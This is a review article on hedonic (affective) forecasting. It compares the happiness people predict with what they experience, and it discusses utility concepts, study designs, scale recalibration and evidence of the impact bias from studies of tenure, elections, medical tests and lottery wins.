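# Hedonic forecasting and the gap between predicted and experienced happiness

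## What is a hedonic forecast?

A hedonic forecast is a person's prediction of how an event, object or circumstance will make them feel. People make such forecasts when they choose a holiday, a degree course or a spouse partly for the happiness they expect from it, but what they later feel does not always match. Psychologists and economists have measured the mismatch since about 1990. It also interests philosophers because it bears on whether people's choices are a good guide to what is good for them. Public policy also depends on hedonic forecasts. Surveys on health care and the environment often ask people how they would feel in a state of health, or in surroundings, other than their own. Loewenstein and Schkade (1997) pointed out in *Wouldn't It Be Nice?* that policies based on the answers are sound only if those forecasts are reasonably accurate.

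Someone in a cold flat in January books a two-week holiday in the south for August. Loewenstein and Schkade list this among the choices that people tend to get wrong, presumably because in January the traveller imagines warmth as purely pleasant, but by August it is warm at home and too hot in the south to walk around at noon. To explain the mistake, we need to separate several things that people usually group together as "enjoying a holiday".

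### Four kinds of utility

Economists use the word utility for how good an outcome is, but they and psychologists have meant different things by it. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman did much to distinguish these meanings, and the definitions here follow *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997).

The holiday's predicted utility is the enjoyment the traveller expects in January. Its experienced utility is how good or bad the fortnight feels as the traveller lives through it, including the swim and the airport queue. Its remembered utility is how good the fortnight seems when the traveller looks back in October. Its decision utility is its weight in the choice, which an observer infers from what the traveller chooses or gives up. If the traveller gives up a new sofa to pay for the trip, the trip had the greater decision utility, regardless of how anyone felt about either.

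These four can differ for the same holiday. *What to Do on Spring Break?* (Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues, 2003) followed 41 American students through a spring vacation. About two weeks before leaving, the students predicted how much they would enjoy it and how strongly they would feel various good and bad emotions. During the trip, they answered the same questions about the present moment whenever a handheld computer beeped, seven times a day. Four weeks after the break they answered from memory, and about a week later they said whether they would take the same vacation again. Both the predictions and the memories were more positive than the average of the reports made during the trip, but they also included stronger negative feelings. In a statistical model that included predicted, experienced and remembered enjoyment, only remembered enjoyment independently predicted the wish to go again.

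Where the students' memories of the trip differed from their reports during it, their wish to go again was more in line with their memories, although the memories matched the reports fairly closely overall. The sample is small, and saying they wanted to go again doesn't mean the students would book another trip. They may also have looked back on the trip to answer that question, as they did for the memory questions, which could make the two sets of answers more closely related than memory and actual choice are.

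### Wrong forecasts and poor choices

The forecast error is predicted utility minus experienced utility. It is positive when people expected to feel better than they did, and negative when they expected to feel worse. For example, a patient who expects a visit to the dentist to rate 2 out of 10, but then rates it 4 because it was less unpleasant than feared, has a forecast error of −2.

An error in the forecast differs from an error in the choice. Suppose the traveller can only go to the coast or stay at home, and goes to the coast in every case. Three invented ratings, each from 0 to 10, are enough to distinguish the possible cases.

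| | Coast, as predicted | Coast, as experienced | Home, as it would have felt | Forecast error for the coast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong forecast, good choice | 8 | 6 | 4 | +2 |
| Right forecast, poor choice | 6 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Wrong forecast, poor choice | 8 | 6 | 7 | +2 |

Suppose a traveller expects a trip to the coast to rate 8, experiences it as a 6, and would have rated staying home a 4. The traveller comes back disappointed, but the coast was still the better option, and a perfect forecast would have led to the same booking. If the ratings are instead 6, 6 and 8, the coast was exactly as expected, but the traveller would have been happier at home. They may have underrated home, or judged it correctly and gone anyway because they had promised the children, or booked out of habit without making a forecast. Of the three cases, only with ratings of 8, 6 and 7 is the error about the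 coast enough by itself to lead to the worse choice. Even if the traveller correctly rated home a 7, they would have expected the coast to be a point better, and it turned out a point worse.

The arithmetic generalises. A person who picks whichever of two options has the higher predicted utility will pick the coast when home would have been better only if

error for the coast − error for home > experienced utility of home − experienced utility of the coast.

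Equal forecast errors cancel out when people compare options. Someone who overrates every holiday by two points will still choose the best holiday, although they may take too many holidays at the expense of things they judge correctly. A large error also does no harm when one option is better than the others by a wider margin. So even a large average forecast error doesn't show that anyone chose badly. Showing that also requires knowing how the alternatives would have felt, which is harder to find out because nobody experiences the option they turned down.

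### From felt utility to chosen utility, and back

For most of the twentieth century, economists would have found the table above hard to understand, because their concept of utility didn't cover what its columns describe. Earlier economists had used a broader concept. When the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote about utility in 1789, he meant pleasure and pain, and nineteenth-century economists kept that meaning. In 1881 one of them, Francis Edgeworth, imagined a machine that would continuously record how much pleasure a person felt. The person's happiness over any period would then be the area under the curve.

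Economists gradually gave this up in favour of decision utility. Kahneman and his co-authors report two standard arguments for the change. The first is that nobody can observe or measure another person's feelings. The second is that nobody needs to, since rational people who want to feel good will choose what makes them feel good, so their choices already provide all the information. The older meaning survived among philosophers, as Kahneman (2008) notes in *QALYs versus Experience*.

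Decision utility is adequate for studying markets, but it cannot by itself show that a choice was a mistake. If the traveller books the coast, the economist infers that the coast had the higher utility for them, then uses that higher utility to explain the booking. The economist could explain any other booking the same way. Choices can reveal inconsistency, as when someone prefers the coast to the mountains on Monday and the mountains to the coast on Tuesday, though nothing has changed in between. But the inconsistency doesn't show which choice was wrong, and there would be none to find in someone who chose the worse holiday every year.

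Kahneman and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a man with profound amnesia who has two toasters. One works normally. The other gives him an electric shock when he takes out the toast, and he gasps and pulls back his hand. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he has no preference between the toasters. They have equal decision utility but different experienced utility, and an observer who recorded only his choices would miss the difference.

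Psychologists have long measured private sensations such as loudness and warmth, which is one answer to the claim that feelings cannot be measured. These sensations are just as subjective as pleasure, yet people's reports of loudness rise with the physical intensity of the sound in a regular way that is similar from one person to the next. Reports of how pleasant a sugar solution tastes, or how much an electric shock hurts, are similarly regular.

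Their theory starts from instant utility, which is how good or bad a single moment feels, with zero for a moment that is neither. It then asks how a string of moments adds up, and it imposes three conditions. Adding a neutral stretch to an episode leaves its total utility unchanged. Making any moment better never makes the total worse. And replacing one part of an episode by a part with a higher total raises the total of the whole. From these conditions (and some technical ones) it follows that episodes rank in the order of Edgeworth's area under the curve:

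total utility = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

Here u(t) is the instant utility at time t, and v converts the ratings to a suitable scale while preserving their order and zero point. The result depends on duration but not on the order of events, except when an earlier event changes how a later one feels. Under this formula, adding pain to an episode therefore cannot improve it.

People's memories of pain barely reflect how long it lasted. Colonoscopy patients in Toronto rated their pain every minute and later judged how bad the procedure had been. The procedures lasted 23 minutes on average and varied widely in length, but length had almost no correlation (0.03) with the later judgements. The average of the pain at the worst moment and in the final moments predicted those judgements much better (a correlation of 0.67).

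People can also neglect duration when they rely on memory to choose which experience to repeat. In one experiment, participants held one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds in one trial. In another, they held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds and kept it in for 30 more while the experimenter, without telling them, warmed the water to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When participants then chose which trial to repeat, 22 of 32 chose the longer one, despite the extra 30 seconds of discomfort. The preference came mainly from the 21 people whose pain had clearly eased towards the end, 17 of whom chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the 11 who had felt no clear easing. They do not seem to have wanted the extra pain for its own sake, since people who compare written profiles of a long and a short trial side by side almost always choose the short one.

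If utility means whatever people choose, people maximise it by definition. Once experienced utility is measured separately, an experiment can refute the claim that people maximise it, and the cold-water experiment does so for at least one kind of choice. Kahneman and his co-authors acknowledge that this kind is narrow. Their experiments used short, mostly unpleasant episodes in which people sat passively, unlike a fortnight's holiday. They also applied their measure only where "a separate value judgment" makes experienced utility the relevant standard. Kahneman later came to think that people's satisfaction with their lives matters as well as how their moments feel.

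### The start of the research

Before anyone measured how well people predict their own enjoyment, some suspected that they do it poorly. In 1976 the economist Tibor Scitovsky argued that American consumers spend too much on comforts and too little on pleasures, partly because they do not understand what they will enjoy. He had no data on enjoyment, so he had to appeal to his readers' intuitions.

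Two years later, in *Bounded Rationality, Ambiguity, and the Engineering of Choice*, the organisation theorist James March (1978) brought the problem into the theory of choice. He wrote that rational choice involves two guesses, one about what will happen and one about what the chooser will prefer when it does. A traveller, for example, guesses what the weather will be like in August and how much they will care about it then. Researchers had already studied guesses about consequences a good deal, and March drew attention to guesses about preferences.

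Loewenstein and Schkade credit March with the premise that all decisions involve predictions of future tastes or feelings. This goes slightly further than March's own wording, which is about preferences. Someone can correctly predict that they will want another cigarette and still be wrong about how much they will enjoy it. In *Thinking About Values in Prospect and Retrospect*, Huber, Lynch and colleagues (1997) asked explicitly how well people anticipate the utility they will experience. They concluded that people generally do this badly, that they do worse as the delay grows, and that a choice that looks rational when someone makes it may look silly afterwards. They therefore advised that the less people can predict their future tastes, the less weight they should give to distant outcomes.

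Loewenstein and Schkade credit Kahneman and Jackie Snell with the first work to explicitly study predictions of feelings. In *Predicting a changing taste* (1992), Kahneman and Snell distinguished decision, experienced and predicted utility and tested whether people could forecast experienced utility. By Loewenstein and Schkade's account, participants ate a portion of ice cream or plain yogurt on eight consecutive days while listening to music. At the start they predicted how their liking would change, and each day they rated the experience. Those who ate ice cream expected to tire of it, and did. Those who ate plain yogurt also expected to like it less over time, but came to like it more, or at least to dislike it less.

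People's tastes changed substantially over the week, but the change each person predicted had almost no correlation with the change they experienced. Someone who expected to tire quickly of the food was about as likely as anyone else to end up enjoying it. Individual forecasts can be this inaccurate even when the average error is close to zero, because some people guess too high and others too low. Loewenstein and Schkade interpreted the study as showing that forecasts were inaccurate but not strongly biased in one direction.

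They circulated their review as a manuscript in 1997 and published it in 1999. It brought this work together with scattered findings on illness, fear, drug craving, shopping and many other topics. Few of the researchers behind those findings saw themselves as working on a common subject. The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert, who were then studying the same errors, called the making of hedonic forecasts "affective forecasting", and most psychologists now use their term.

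Loewenstein and Schkade wrote that the great majority of hedonic forecasts are "reasonably accurate", and they thought it foolish to conclude from the many errors in the literature that people seldom know what will make them happy. They pointed out that people know they will feel bad if they lose their job or fail an exam, and that the first days of a new job will be stressful. People may misjudge whether dinner or a film will make the better evening, but they know that either is better than a trip to the dentist. Getting such large differences right is enough for many decisions, even if predictions about small differences are no better than chance.

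They suggested that the published studies look so much worse because researchers mostly test forecasts where they expect to find errors. If so, the share of studies that report an error is a poor guide to the share of everyday forecasts that go wrong. Their own reassurance has no figure to support it either, because they based it on familiar examples rather than a sample of everyday forecasts. It is still plausible, and they did not offer it as a reason to ignore the errors. A rare mistake can have serious consequences, as when someone tries crack believing they can resist the craving, or marries on the rebound.

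## How can a predicted feeling be compared with a felt one?

To measure a forecast error, a researcher needs two numbers, one for the feeling a person expected and one for the feeling they had. The person gives these numbers at different times and may change in between, partly because the researcher asked for a prediction. Loewenstein and Schkade compare several ways of getting the two numbers, using the example of expectant parents who predict, on a scale from 0 to 100, how happy they will be on their first child's first birthday.

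### Research designs

The most direct method is to follow the same parents. They make their prediction during the pregnancy, and on the birthday they rate their current happiness on the same scale. Subtracting one rating from the other gives an error for each parent, so the researcher can also study what kind of parent predicts well. Loewenstein and Schkade think this is usually the best design, but it only works for events that a researcher can foresee and wait for, such as a birth. It doesn't work for most earthquakes or for a process as slow as climate change.

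Participants also drop out of long studies. In *Highly accurate prediction of emotions surrounding the attacks of September 11, 2001*, Doré, Meksin and colleagues (2016) used surveys in which Americans reported how they felt about the attacks and predicted how they would feel later. The first survey was sent within days of the attacks, and the others in 2002, 2004 and 2011. Of the 2,117 people who completed the first, only 202 completed all four. These 202 were similar in age, gender, politics and religion to the people who answered only once, but they may still have differed from them as forecasters. In a study of new parents, those having the worst year might be too tired to reply, which would make the group's forecasts look less overoptimistic than they were.

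A researcher can compare one group's predictions with another group's reports of what they felt. Each person answers only once, so no one's prediction can affect their own report. But the study can't measure any one person's error, and it needs more people to detect the same average error because ordinary differences between people no longer cancel out.

Loewenstein and Schkade suggest that a hybrid of the two designs may be better than either. Half the parents, chosen at random, predict their happiness, and all of them report it on the birthday. Suppose the predictors expect 80 on average and later report 74, while the other parents report 70. The 4-point difference between the groups' reports estimates the effect of having made a prediction. The forecasts were therefore about 10 points too high, although comparing them with the predictors' own reports gives an error of only 6.

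Loewenstein and Adler (1995), in *A Bias in the Prediction of Tastes*, used this design with coffee mugs, measuring prices instead of feelings. People usually want more money for a thing once they own it, and the experiment tested whether they foresee this. At Carnegie Mellon University, students predicted on average that they would sell a mug for $3.73 if given one. Once they had it, they asked for $5.40, and classmates who had made no prediction asked for $6.46. At the University of Pittsburgh the three figures were $3.27, $4.56 and $4.98. In both places the predictors later asked for less than the other students, as would happen if making a prediction had lowered their later price. These differences were not statistically significant, however, and Loewenstein and Adler read them only as a hint of weak anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already given.

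When a study begins after the event, researchers can ask people how happy they are and how happy they had expected to be. Loewenstein and Schkade describe how Suedfeld and colleagues (1982) put such questions to prisoners in long-term solitary confinement. The answers are prone to hindsight bias. A mother of a one-year-old who now rates her happiness at 65 is likely to remember having expected something near 65, so her measured error shrinks or disappears. This isn't certain, since people may remember an expectation well because events contradicted it.

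To study effects that take a decade, researchers can compare predictions from people facing an event with reports from people who have already experienced it. For example, couples expecting a first child predict how it will change their happiness over the next ten years, while couples who had their first child up to ten years ago report how it has changed theirs. Loewenstein and Frederick (1997) used this design for changes such as weight gain and the decline of fish stocks. The two groups are difficult to match, because anyone can predict how gaining weight would feel, but only people who have gained weight can report on it, and they may be the people who mind it least.

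The design also relies on memory. Kent (1985) asked 44 dental patients to rate the pain of an appointment on a 100-point scale. On average, they expected 16.5 beforehand, reported 9.0 just afterwards and remembered 17.9 three months later. Comparing the predictions with the memories would have shown almost no error.

Since the designs have different weaknesses, a result found with more than one is more convincing. Tomlinson, Carmichael and colleagues (2010) asked people to predict their happiness after starting or ending a romantic relationship. They ran two studies that compared different people and one that followed the same people over time, and concluded that people's predictions were generally inaccurate.

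### How a prediction can change the later answer

Predicting a feeling can change how a person later feels or what they report. A father who told a researcher that parenthood would be pure joy may feel worse about a mixed year because his prediction makes the disappointment more noticeable. Or he may try harder to enjoy the year because he said he would, which can make the prediction come true. He may also, on the child's birthday, write down the number he remembers giving without examining his feelings.

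Disappointment moves a person's report away from his prediction, while self-fulfilment and repetition move it closer. In the hybrid design these effects can cancel out, so equal averages in the two halves don't prove that predicting had no effect. If the predictors' reports are closer to their predictions, the averages cannot show whether predicting changed their feelings or they merely repeated their predictions. If their feelings changed, their forecasts really did become more accurate.

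Loewenstein and Adler found clearer signs of anchoring in a second experiment, at Northwestern University. They told 53 people that a coin toss would decide whether they got a mug, and asked what price they would want for it if they won, which averaged $4.16. The winners then said what price they would choose if they could answer again, and the average rose only to $4.69. People who had received a mug without first naming a price asked $5.96. Both groups owned the same mug, so the difference of $1.27 suggests the winners stayed close to their earlier answer. The winners also had little reason to think hard about the new price, since they knew it would not take effect.

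### When the scale changes

Comparing two ratings assumes that the numbers mean the same thing both times. Scale recalibration, a change in what a person means by the points on the scale, breaks this assumption. Having a child could easily cause it, because it may bring higher highs and lower lows than the parents had known before. The two questions must also be about the same thing, since how parents feel about their baby may differ from how they feel in general.

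Let p be the feeling a father expects and e the feeling he has. Before the birth he turns feelings into numbers by a rule s₀, and a year later by a rule s₁. Then

measured error = s₀(p) − s₁(e) = [s₀(p) − s₀(e)] + [s₀(e) − s₁(e)]

The first bracket is his forecast error, measured on his old scale, and the second is recalibration. Suppose he predicts 75 and then feels exactly as he expected. But his child's birth was happier than anything he had known, and 100 now stands for that, so he rates the same feeling 65. The measured error is +10, although his forecast was correct. If sleepless nights had instead lowered what he means by 0, he might rate the same feeling 80 and seem to have been too pessimistic.

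Comparing a predicted rating with a later reported one can't separate a forecasting error from a change in how the person uses the scale. Using different people for the predictions and the reports doesn't help either, because expectant parents would still use the scale as people do before having a child, and experienced parents would use it as people do afterwards.

A changed rating can also reflect a real change in feeling. Broken sleep may bother a father less over time because of hedonic adaptation, the weakening of an emotional response to a lasting circumstance. In *Abandoning the language of "response shift"*, Ubel, Peeters and Smith (2010) objected that quality-of-life researchers were using "response shift" for both recalibration, which they class as measurement error, and adaptation, which they class as a true cause of change. The distinction matters especially in research on illness,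 where Ubel and others have tested for recalibration among patients with lung disease or diabetes.

### What a calm rating can miss

Even with a stable scale, a mother might predict 70, report 70 and still feel that she had no idea what to expect. One reason is that a single number combines tenderness, boredom and worry. Separate ratings would help, though they are harder to analyse. Loewenstein and Schkade consider another reason harder to deal with. The mother was calm when she predicted, and she can know that exhaustion at four in the morning is very unpleasant without being able to call up the feeling.

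Research on memory for pain suggests that people can rate a pain they cannot call up, because they know roughly how bad that kind of pain is. When Morley (1993) asked people to recall a painful event, 59% could recall something of the sensation, 41% could recall nothing of it, and nobody felt the pain again. Niven and Brodie (1995) found that women who had never given birth rated the pain of labour much as mothers did.

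Read and Loewenstein (1999), in *Enduring Pain for Money*, tested whether ratings miss something that affects choices. Their 82 participants were students and staff at the University of Illinois. Most held a hand in a bucket of ice water at about 2°C for 30 seconds while screwing a nut on and off a bolt. Some believed the study was about the perception of cold and focused on the sensation. The others were distracted from it because they believed the study was a test of dexterity. Half of each group answered questions immediately and the other half a week later. A control group saw the bucket and heard what the others had to do, but never felt the water.

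Everyone then considered 15 offers to put a hand in the water for 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 minutes in return for $1, $3 or $5. They knew that one of their answers, drawn at random at the next session, would count. They also rated how intense and how distressing the pain was, or would be, on seven-point scales. In the table, lower ratings mean more pain.

| Group | Offers accepted, out of 15 | Intensity | Distress |
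|---|---|---|---|
| Attended to the cold, asked at once | 4.7 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Attended to the cold, asked a week later | 3.9 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Distracted, asked at once | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Distracted, asked a week later | 5.6 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Never felt the water | 9.9 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Taken together, the people who had felt the water accepted 4.2 offers on average, and the control group accepted 9.9. Yet the two groups' ratings were almost the same, at 2.8 and 3.1 for intensity and 2.9 and 3.2 for distress. The control group's willingness to go in for so little money suggests that people who had never felt the water didn't know how much it hurt, though a researcher who had only the ratings would conclude that they did.

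The ratings did differ in one respect, with distracted participants rating the distress as worse just after the water than a week later. They also accepted fewer offers just after the water. Willingness measures decision utility, so it isn't a direct measure of feeling either. People who had never tried the water may have accepted more offers partly out of curiosity. The other participants gave their ratings after the pain had ended, so the study compares expected pain with remembered pain, even if some were remembering it only moments later.

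The experiment also provides evidence on reused answers, because all participants considered the offers again a week after they first answered. Of the 82 participants, 51% accepted the same number both times, and another 26% differed by one. Reused answers could explain this, but so could stable preferences. A comparison within the distracted groups is more informative. Those who had first answered straight after the water accepted 3.1 offers a week later, while those answering for the first time after a week accepted 5.6. Both had felt the water a week earlier, but only the first group had an earlier answer to reuse. That group also faced the draw within minutes, which seems to have made people more cautious, although willingness fell by less than one offer between the two occasions in the other groups that had felt the water. The difference between 3.1 and 5.6 was only just statistically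 significant.

### Average error and individual accuracy

Researchers who have trustworthy pairs of ratings can judge them by the average error or by the correlation between predictions and later feelings, which shows whether the people who expected to be happiest were in fact the happiest. The figures below are invented and show five expectant parents' predictions with two possible outcomes.

| Parent | Predicted | Felt, if errors are scattered | Error | Felt, if everyone is equally wrong | Error |
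|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 75 | −15 | 45 | +15 |
| B | 65 | 60 | +5 | 50 | +15 |
| C | 70 | 80 | −10 | 55 | +15 |
| D | 75 | 55 | +20 | 60 | +15 |
| E | 80 | 80 | 0 | 65 | +15 |
| Average | 70 | 70 | 0 | 55 | +15 |

When the errors are scattered, they average zero, but the correlation is only 0.07, so a parent's forecast is almost no help in predicting how happy that parent will be. If every parent's forecast is 15 points too high, the correlation is 1. A midwife could then correct each forecast by subtracting 15, but subtracting a fixed number would not help the parents with scattered errors.

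The Association for Psychological Science's *Are We Bad at Forecasting Our Emotions?* describes a 2012 reanalysis by Mathieu and Gosling of 16 studies with 1,074 participants. They found that people looked like better forecasters when judged by their position relative to others than by their average error. Gosling's example is a clinic whose clients are usually less upset by a positive HIV test than they expected. The clinic can still use their forecasts to decide who is likely to need a counsellor most.

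In *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting* (Christophe and Hansenne, 2021), 295 people predicted how they would feel about a personal event four weeks away, then rated how they actually felt within eight hours of the event. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average error was −0.51, and the correlation between predicted and felt ratings was 0.70. Part of that correlation arises because some participants chose a good event and others a bad one, and good events feel better than bad ones. The published averages and spreads imply a correlation of about 0.6 among events of the same kind, which is still high.

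Other studies found different combinations of average error and correlation. Kent's dental patients did badly on both measures. They expected nearly twice the pain they reported, and the correlation between expected and reported pain was only 0.16. Doré and colleagues found almost no average error over the whole study, and people who predicted stronger negative feelings about the attacks tended to report stronger ones later.

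Forecasts and later ratings can correlate highly even when people have no insight into the event, because cheerful people may give high ratings to everything. This probably mattered little in Christophe and Hansenne's study, where general happiness correlated at only about 0.2 with both the forecasts and the later ratings.

A high correlation also doesn't show that people choose well between two options. The correlation can be perfect for each option even if everyone overrates one and judges the other correctly. This kind of mismatch led the traveller to choose the coast when home would have been better.

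## Which events do people misjudge, and in which direction?

The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022) reviews the research and concludes that people predict very accurately whether an event will make them feel good or bad, but often misjudge how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last. In most published studies, people overestimate the feeling's strength or duration, an error psychologists call the impact bias.

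The impact bias leads people to predict too much happiness after good events and too little after bad ones, so the forecast errors have opposite signs. A professor who expects happiness of 6 out of 7 after a promotion, but feels a 5, has an error of +1. A colleague who expects a 3 after a rejection, but feels a 4, has an error of −1. Their average error is zero, even though both overestimated the impact of the decision.

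### Rejection, defeat and bad news

The best-known evidence comes from *Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998), which includes a study of tenure, the permanent post that an American university grants or refuses an assistant professor after some years. The researchers wrote to the assistant professors in the liberal arts college of the University of Texas at Austin and to everyone the college had considered for tenure between 1984 and 1994, except the psychologists. The 33 assistant professors who replied predicted how happy they would be, from 1 to 7, at various times in the ten years after getting or being denied tenure. The 67 former assistant professors who replied reported their current happiness.

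| | Happiness expected | Happiness reported | Number reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got tenure, first five years | 5.90 | 5.24 | 25 |
| Failed to get it, first five years | 3.42 | 4.71 | 7 |
| Got tenure, next five years | 5.65 | 5.82 | 22 |
| Failed to get it, next five years | 4.97 | 5.23 | 13 |

The assistant professors expected the tenure decision to make a difference of about 2.5 points in happiness over the first five years, but the people who had been through it differed by about half a point. For the next five years, the expected difference was 0.7 and the reported difference was 0.6. The assistant professors were right that the decision would eventually matter much less, but they expected this to take longer than it seems to have done.

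Only seven respondents had failed to get tenure within the past five years. That is far too few to show that the failure had no lasting effect, and the true difference could easily be a point larger. Loewenstein and Schkade pointed out that those who took it worst may also not have returned the questionnaire.

Gilbert and colleagues found a similar error about break-ups. Among 532 psychology students, 194 had never been through the end of a close romantic relationship. On average, they rated their present happiness at 5.27 out of 7 and expected it to be 3.89 two months after a break-up. The 36 students whose relationship had ended within the past two months averaged 5.42. Some of them had presumably ended the relationship themselves and were glad of it. Tenure decisions are a better test in this respect because almost no one wants to be denied tenure.

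Both studies compared different people, and the students who had avoided break-ups may have been the ones who would have taken a break-up hardest. An election avoids this problem because researchers can question the same voters before and after a result that no single voter can decide. In November 1994, Gilbert and colleagues stopped 57 people as they left a polling station on the Austin campus. The voters rated their happiness and predicted how happy they would be a month after the election for governor of Texas if George W. Bush won and if Ann Richards won. Bush won, and a month later the researchers reached 25 of the voters by telephone.

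Richards's supporters had rated their happiness at 5.00 on election day and had expected it to fall to 4.07 if Bush won. It was 5.33. Bush's supporters had started at 4.10 and expected 4.90, but they reported 4.40, a shortfall that could easily be chance in so small a group. (The paper's table lists 15 Richards supporters and 10 Bush supporters among the 25, while its text gives the numbers the other way round.)

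Richards's supporters also came to think better of Bush. They had rated him 2.93 on a scale from 1 (an awful governor) to 7 (a fantastic one) and expected their opinion to stay the same, but a month later they rated him 3.60. He had not yet taken office, so his record as governor can't explain the change, although Loewenstein and Schkade wondered whether he had done a better job than his opponents had feared.

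*Psychological Forecasting in the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* (2026) tested whether people could foresee both their emotional reactions to the result and any changes in more lasting traits, including how they saw themselves and the world. To judge such forecasts, researchers need to know how long reactions to an election last. In *Trajectories of Psychological Outcomes During the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election*, Stavrova and colleagues (2026) surveyed a sample of Americans, half Democratic supporters and half Republican, seven times from three weeks before the vote to 16 weeks after it.

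Some earlier studies found that supporters of the losing side suffered after an election, as Stavrova and colleagues note, but others found that their wellbeing barely changed. If the true effect varies this much, the same gloomy forecast could be far too pessimistic after one election and about right after another. The Texas result is therefore good evidence about one group of voters in 1994 but weaker evidence about voters in general.

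Like an election, a medical test has a result that comes on a known date and that the person waiting cannot change. Loewenstein and Schkade describe a study by Sieff, Dawes and Loewenstein of people who came to a clinic for an HIV test. Those being tested filled in a 21-item mood questionnaire twice, first as they expected to feel about five weeks after a negative result, then as they expected to feel about five weeks after a positive one.

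Too few of the clinic's visitors tested positive for the researchers to compare those people's forecasts with their later moods, so they advertised in local newspapers for people who had received a positive result 4 to 10 weeks earlier. This group reported less misery than the clinic's visitors had expected to feel, but people who answer such an advertisement may be coping unusually well. The evidence about good news is better because the researchers followed the same people throughout. Those who tested negative felt less elated than they had predicted.

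The five-week delay probably mattered a lot. In *Changes in immune and psychological measures as a function of anticipation* (1990), most people who learned they had HIV showed clinical levels of anxiety and intrusive thoughts that week, but these returned to their earlier, non-clinical levels within five weeks. Someone who predicted terrible distress for the first few days would probably have been right.

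Other evidence suggests that the harm sometimes lasted longer. *Disclosure of HIV Antibody Status* drew on a long-running study of men who could ask for their test results starting in early 1986. Learning of a positive result significantly harmed their mental health, and learning of a negative one improved it. This is compatible with an impact bias, since bad news can do harm and still do less than people feared, but it counts against the idea that people are unaffected by such a result.

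Many people at risk of Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder, refuse to be tested for it. Yet Loewenstein and Schkade cite several studies that found little distress among people who learned that they had the disease or were at increased risk of it. They treat this as only a hint of a forecast error, because nobody recorded how the people who refused testing had expected to feel. People could also refuse for other reasons, such as the lack of a treatment.

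Researchers who directly asked people to predict their pain or fear found that they tend to overestimate it. Kent's dental patients expected nearly twice the pain they reported, and overestimated most when they were anxious about the appointment. Arntz and colleagues also found that dental patients strongly overestimated their pain. The psychologist Stanley Rachman reviewed many studies of fear and found the same tendency in people with phobias and in patients with panic disorder. People without an anxiety problem can also overestimate their fear. Military trainees on a parachuting course, for example, expected to be more frightened on their last and hardest jump than they were.

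### Good news and good fortune

The evidence about good events is weaker and less consistent. When Gilbert and colleagues combined their studies of relationships, tenure and the election, the overestimate for bad outcomes had an effect size of about 0.4, where 0 means no difference and 1 is the maximum. For good outcomes the effect size was between 0.02 and 0.12, depending on how it was calculated.

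Single students' forecasts of how happy they would be in a relationship were close to what students in relationships reported. The 334 students without a partner rated their current happiness at 5.17 and expected it to be 5.79 six months into a relationship. The 57 students who had been in a relationship for up to six months reported 5.91, and the 141 who had been in one for longer reported 5.71. Happier students may find partners more easily, though, so the comparison doesn't show that a relationship would have made the single students as happy as they expected. Tomlinson and her colleagues, who also followed some people over time, judged forecasts about new relationships to be generally inaccurate.

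People do overestimate some good outcomes, as the clinic's visitors who tested negative for HIV did. Assistant professors also expected to be about 0.7 points happier after getting tenure than recently tenured professors were. The Happier Lives Institute describes a study by Smith and colleagues in which kidney patients predicted their quality of life a year after a transplant. They expected it to rise by about 25 points on a scale from 0 to 100. It rose by 15, so they were right to expect a considerable improvement but overestimated it by two-thirds.

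Holidays seem to produce a smaller error of the same kind. Mitchell and colleagues questioned tourists on a trip round Europe, students going home for Thanksgiving and students on a three-week bicycle tour. All three groups tended to slightly overestimate how happy they would be. But the researchers seem to have selected people who expected to enjoy themselves. If some of them had high expectations partly by chance, their later ratings would tend to be lower even without any general bias towards optimism.

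Popular accounts often cite lottery winners. Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman (1978) questioned 22 people who had won between $50,000 and $1,000,000 in the Illinois State Lottery within the past year. The winners rated their happiness at an average of 4.00 out of 5, and a roughly matched comparison group averaged 3.82. Twenty-nine people paralysed in accidents within the past year averaged 2.96. Many readers have concluded that neither a fortune nor a catastrophe makes much difference to happiness, and that people are badly wrong to expect otherwise.

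The study provides little support for either conclusion. It had no forecasts to compare with the outcomes, because nobody can identify next year's winners or accident victims in advance. Loewenstein and Schkade guessed that both groups would probably have overestimated the impact. The study also had no measure of the winners' happiness before they won, and with only 22 winners, it could have missed a real gain. The accident victims differed from the comparison group by 0.86 on a five-point scale, which is hard to call small.

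Larger studies found that winning the lottery does improve well-being. *Money and Mental Wellbeing* (Gardner and Oswald, 2007) used a British survey that questioned the same people every year. Two years after winning between £1,000 and £120,000, people had better mental health than those who had won nothing or only a small prize. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw. Large prizes raised life satisfaction, and the gain showed no sign of fading after more than a decade. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller.

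In these studies, lottery winners seem to end up somewhat more satisfied than before, contrary to the belief that they soon end up no better off. The studies don't show how well people predict the effect of winning, because they have no forecasts to compare with the results either. People who expect a jackpot to bring lasting bliss may still be wrong.

### Changes that last for years

Most changes in people's lives are less dramatic than a jackpot, and many take years. Loewenstein and Frederick asked some people how various changes over the next decade would affect their wellbeing, and others how matching changes over the past decade had affected theirs. Some were personal, such as a higher income, more free time, weight gain or a painful chronic illness. Others concerned society or the environment, such as more coffee shops, a lower risk of nuclear war, worse air pollution or the destruction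 of rain forests.

People expected future changes to affect their wellbeing much more than other people thought matching past changes had affected theirs. This pattern held across very different kinds of change, but it can't show on its own whether the forecasts or the recollections were wrong. People might overestimate how much future changes will affect them, but they could also underestimate how much past changes did. Someone who has grown used to dirtier air, for example, may not know how much better they would feel without it.

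In *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events*, Odermatt and Stutzer (2019) avoided the problem of memory by using a long-running German survey in which people rated their life satisfaction and predicted what it would be in five years. They compared the predictions of people who had recently married, lost a spouse, lost a job or become disabled with the same people's ratings five years later. Recently married people overestimated their future satisfaction, while recently widowed people underestimated it. Odermatt and Stutzer attribute the errors at least partly to hedonic adaptation that people did not foresee.

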